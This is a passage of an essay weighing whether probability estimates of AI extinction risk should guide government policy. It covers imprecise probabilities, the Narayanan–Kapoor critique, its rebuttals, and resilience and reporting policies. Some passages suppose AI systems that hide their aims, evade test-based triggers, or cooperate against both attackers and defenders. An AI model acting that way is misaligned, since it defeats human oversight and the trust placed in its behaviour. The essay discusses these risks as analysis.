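Defenders of robust decision making can accept most of this. Lempert and colleagues call their approach consistent with Bayesian theory, but they reverse the usual order, comparing policies first and asking about odds last. In the regulation example, people who put $q$ at 15% and 45% can agree on the adaptive policy while still disagreeing about $q$. Someone who puts it at 1% would still choose no new rules, but the method at least shows that the argument is about whether $q$ is above 13%.

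Another objection is that a range of probabilities doesn't determine which policy to choose without an extra rule. Suppose a government thinks $q$ is between 1% and 60%. If it ranks policies by their lowest average score in that range, the adaptive policy comes first with 57, ahead of licensing with 48 and no new rules with 30. If it ranks them by their highest average score, no new rules comes first with 74.

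The philosopher Adam Elga argued that such rules can also allow people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, so your probability for heads is the whole range from 0% to 100%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and then a second bet that does the reverse. Each bet might be good or bad, so the rules seem to let you refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has since accepted that at least one kind of rule forbids refusing both. But that rule gives strange results in other cases. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, calls his own conclusions about making decisions with them "largely negative".

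The best answer may be that a single probability has the same difficulty. A Bayesian who reduces "somewhere between 1% and 60%" to 10% will choose no new rules, while one who reduces it to 30% will choose the adaptive policy. If there is no good reason to prefer either number, the choice of policy is as arbitrary as it would be with the range, but the arbitrariness is harder for others to see.

The most serious objection to using ranges in long-range forecasting is that a wide range may never narrow. A range from 0% to 100% covers the views of someone certain that the event won't happen and someone certain that it will. Evidence short of proof changes neither view, and every probability in between can still be reached from some starting probability, so the range stays at 0% to 100% however much of this evidence there is. Such a range also can't be wrong, and nobody can calculate a Brier score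 for it without first picking a single probability from it.

New evidence can widen a range. Suppose someone knows whether a claim is true, and you know nothing about it. They write the true answer ("it is so" or "it isn't so") on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then cover the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. If the coin lands showing "it is so", it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads widens to a range of 0% to 100%. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader group of theories, so the problem is not unique to imprecise probabilities. The widening is also reasonable here, because your opinion about the coin now depends on a claim you know nothing about.

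Some philosophers answer the problem of ranges that never narrow by saying that nobody should start from complete ignorance. A range from 1% to 99% narrows to between 91% and almost 100% after five independent observations that are each four times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. But the same evidence would raise a lower limit of one in a million only to 0.1%. Another proposal is to drop any starting view that made the evidence extremely unlikely, but then someone has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. Experts already disagree about whether the lower limit for extinction from AI should be 1% or something far smaller, so people who agree to use ranges would still have to argue about the limits.

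## Whether such estimates should guide policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters' estimates of its dangers differ by factors of a hundred or more. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) advised governments to ignore these estimates. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of an estimated chance that AI will cause human extinction, but not to researchers or companies making such estimates.

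Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a tested theory or a record of skill at similar forecasts, and that estimates of existential risk from AI have none of these. They also hold that a government owes citizens reasons those citizens could accept, and conclude from the two points that the estimates should not inform policy.

### Past cases, theory and skill

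Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every reference class involves some judgement. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it looks at, which is good enough for insurance. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. But Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That may be too strong, but people who use these comparisons do get very different answers.

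A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists for losing control of AI. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

Even the asteroid estimate is incomplete because, as titotal points out, nobody can reliably say whether humanity would deflect the asteroid. A government can still ask how great the danger would be if nobody acted. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers observed that this doesn't work for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A forecaster who says only that AI poses a "10% risk" therefore leaves it unclear which precautions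 they are assuming.

Without cases or a theory, a forecaster might still ask for trust on the basis of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never says less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is:

$$\int_0^{0.01}(0.01-p)^2\,dp=\frac{0.01^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003$$

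They calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take about a trillion questions. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, would require about a hundred million.

These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would give identical answers to 99% of them, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Overestimating the probability of rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction, so their conclusion about AI still holds.

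They also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should answer near the top of their range. Suppose someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The average, 0.34%, has the best expected score, although the middle figure is 0.01%. But the average is also the right number for weighing costs and benefits, so this isn't really a bias.

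Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that worry about extinction draws people into forecasting and AI safety, which fits the experts in the 2022 tournament better than the superforecasters. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. That choice makes sense when deciding who has to justify a restriction, but without considering those reasons, they can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

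They are more comfortable with forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is some evidence of future accuracy. But the tournament's more accurate forecasters held no distinctive view of long-run risk, so a government can't yet use skill at forecasting milestones to decide whose extinction estimate to use.

titotal has more sympathy for guessing. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population can still be confident that it is between ten thousand and a billion, so even a poor guess adds some information. titotal accepts that estimates of extinction risk always involve made-up numbers. But these estimates have no natural lower limit. In one survey, AI experts' answers about extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

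Errors also grow when forecasters multiply uncertain numbers. If six numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{6}}$, or 15. People also influence one another. When the first prominent person to assess a new danger gives a probability, others may settle near it, whether it is 5% or 0.1%.

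titotal concludes that the estimates are "not informative" and more likely to confuse people than to help them. This goes further than distrusting their precision. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 15 can't distinguish 2% from 5%, but it can still distinguish 5% from one in a million. The trouble for policymakers is that experts disagree across that whole range.

### If nobody states a number

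Critics reply that a government with no stated estimate still acts on an implicit one, an argument Bayesians also make against robust decision making. If it rejects a safety rule as too expensive, it is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the cost. But it might instead reject the rule as unfair, and then no one could infer from the decision how large it thinks the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have rough numbers in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate of AI doom optimistic, they commented that it was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic. This implies that they would call an estimate optimistic only if it were around 0.015% or lower.

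*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than predicting the risk itself. This separates the question of values from the question of fact, but the planner still needs to know whether the actual risk exceeds the acceptable level. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses plausibility as a qualitative alternative where likelihood is too hard to judge. It proposes that governments set priorities by a risk's severity, its plausibility and the safeguards available. This avoids false precision, but people who disagree about how likely a risk is will probably also disagree about how plausible it is.

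Giving numbers also makes forecasters accountable. On 15 December 2021 the Metaculus forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34%. It rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Two weeks before the invasion, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Readers could see the Metaculus forecasters change their minds and could later score their forecasts. Readers can't check a forecast of extinction by 2100 this way, but forecasters can say which earlier events would change it.

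A Metaculus employee who defended forecasting against Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The person also sees a 1% chance that an AI-aided cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The mistake couldn't have been found if the person had only said "very unlikely". But if people who work on forecasting can make it, officials can too, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that most policymakers aren't trained to handle very small probabilities.

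### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people because of a disputed belief that reasonable people could reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. The researchers and companies that lost access would be entitled to a reason, and a forecast of 3% is a reason only if the forecasters can explain how they reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor considered most of the written reasons from the 2022 tournament ordinary speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

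The size of the estimate can matter a great deal. With eight billion people at risk, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government taking even the 1% figure literally would consider stopping AI development. They are more critical of people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, avoiding extinction would always come first, however unlikely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

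The comparison doesn't fit people who think the risk is 1% or more, since they can make their case without counting future lives. Nobody would accept a one-in-10,000 chance that a critical part of a nuclear power plant will break. But the plant's engineers can show where their figure comes from, and Narayanan and Kapoor are asking forecasters to do the same.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They did not count nuclear war as speculative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this distinction incoherent and replies that forecasters disagree intensely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups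 of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

Governments take precautions against nuclear war without a well-founded probability that it will happen, which weakens the demand for one in the case of AI. But the comparison doesn't show that governments need the forecasters' numbers. People accept precautions against nuclear war because the weapons exist, two have been used, and anyone can understand how a crisis might escalate. An advocate of AI restrictions could likewise argue from what AI systems have done in tests and accidents, without giving a probability of extinction.

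The AI Futures Project also questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the possibility that AI will erode social trust or entrench discrimination, but nobody has a precise model of those harms either. They can answer that only policies that restrict freedom have to meet the high standard, so a government may fund research on a disputed danger. But laws against discrimination also restrict what companies may do, so they would need to explain why the evidence is better for discrimination.

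Demanding firm evidence can also be dangerous. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others thought such outcomes were historically rare and that the extrapolation relied on too many assumptions. The AI Futures Project compares the second group to people who dismiss speculative AI risks. It acknowledges that one could instead pick a false alarm, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. The COVID-19 example therefore doesn't show how often speculative warnings are right.

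### Would restrictions make things worse?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay also says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. One added that if policies should do some good even when the risk is negligible, they should also do some good when it is high.

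Both objections are sound. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That would support holding off on restrictions for now, but a prediction that restrictions will backfire would still need its own evidence.

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting AI with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Efforts to stop that spread have taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action, and they worked as well as they did partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stricter controls, perhaps including approval for every release. They also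 point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This is a reasonable case against trying to keep AI abilities scarce indefinitely. It is less convincing against a short delay, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. It also has little bearing on an international agreement to slow development everywhere, which would aim to stop the most capable models from existing.

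### Policies that need no agreed estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the internet, people responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing fixes faster, rather than by restricting computers. Automated tools that find software flaws, far faster than people can, were freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. For biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

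The need for resilience is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. RAND suggests that resilience could also bring a strategic advantage, because a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles accidents better might eventually outperform the country that built it first.

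Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They are starting a research organisation, STABL, to study AI's effects.

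Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice, because it needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the president can sometimes do it alone. A fair comparison would therefore be between the resilience that governments are likely to achieve and the restrictions they are likely to enforce.

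Governments can also collect better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the main task for now is to set up ways to find and study risks, rather than to get every rule right. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock want companies to report safety information, outside auditors to check it, and the law to protect employees who reveal dangers. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the US government proposed and then abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

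Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. A government might decide now that if independent tests show a model can plan a biological attack, its developer must meet certain security standards before releasing it. People can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose the standards would cost $10 billion. A sceptic who gives the trigger a 2% chance expects the rule to cost $200 million. Someone more worried, who gives it a 60% chance, expects a cost of $6 billion but thinks the money would be well spent.

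The trigger has to be well chosen, though. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions without a new law.

All of these policies use probabilities to some extent. Winter and Bullock want to prepare for many futures instead of relying on predictions, but they assume a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. A more modest programme could depend much less on probabilities, since reporting rules are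 cheap enough to be worthwhile at almost any level of risk that people seriously defend.

### When the evidence may come too late

Waiting for evidence works only if there is time to act on it. If AI improves extremely fast, and systems often behave well while hiding other aims, waiting until the danger is clear may leave too little time to do the necessary research and prepare. But preparing early has drawbacks too, and the danger may never appear. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this trade-off the "evidence dilemma".

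Winter and Bullock think it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. A government that started hiring after the first clear warning might face systems far more capable than those that prompted it. Systems that hide their aims might also never set off a trigger that depends on tests.

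People have sometimes acted before there was evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that in early research on global warming and the ozone hole, scientists predicted damage before anyone detected it. But those predictions rested on testable physics and chemistry, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI risk lacks such a theory.

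Resilience has limits too. Stronger hospitals and power grids would help against criminals who use AI, and probably against many accidents. The AI Futures Project argues that they would not be enough against AI systems far more capable than people. If attackers and defenders both relied on AI systems with hidden aims of their own, those systems might cooperate against both sides. The case for resilience therefore depends on what kind of catastrophe people expect, even though they don't have to agree on how likely one is.

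### Where the two sides disagree

The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies. Both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, so governments can pursue all of these without settling the argument about probabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much warning there will be. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to leave time to adapt. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to automate their own research, where regulation and cautious customers are much less of an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can do such work by giving agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly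 doubled, which supports the AI Futures Project's view, although speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers while the pace of research keeps rising, the case for preparing early will be much stronger.

People also disagree about whether restrictions would work. Useful evidence includes how long freely available models take to match the best ones, whether controls lengthen that delay, and what defenders do with the extra time. A delay of a few months in which nobody fixes anything would support Kapoor and Narayanan, while a longer one in which hospitals and power companies repaired their systems would support at least temporary limits.

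Evidence can't settle how sure a government must be before it limits people's freedom in order to prevent an irreversible disaster. Two people could agree that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and agree on everything people would lose under a restriction, but still disagree about whether a majority may impose it on those who find the reasons unconvincing.
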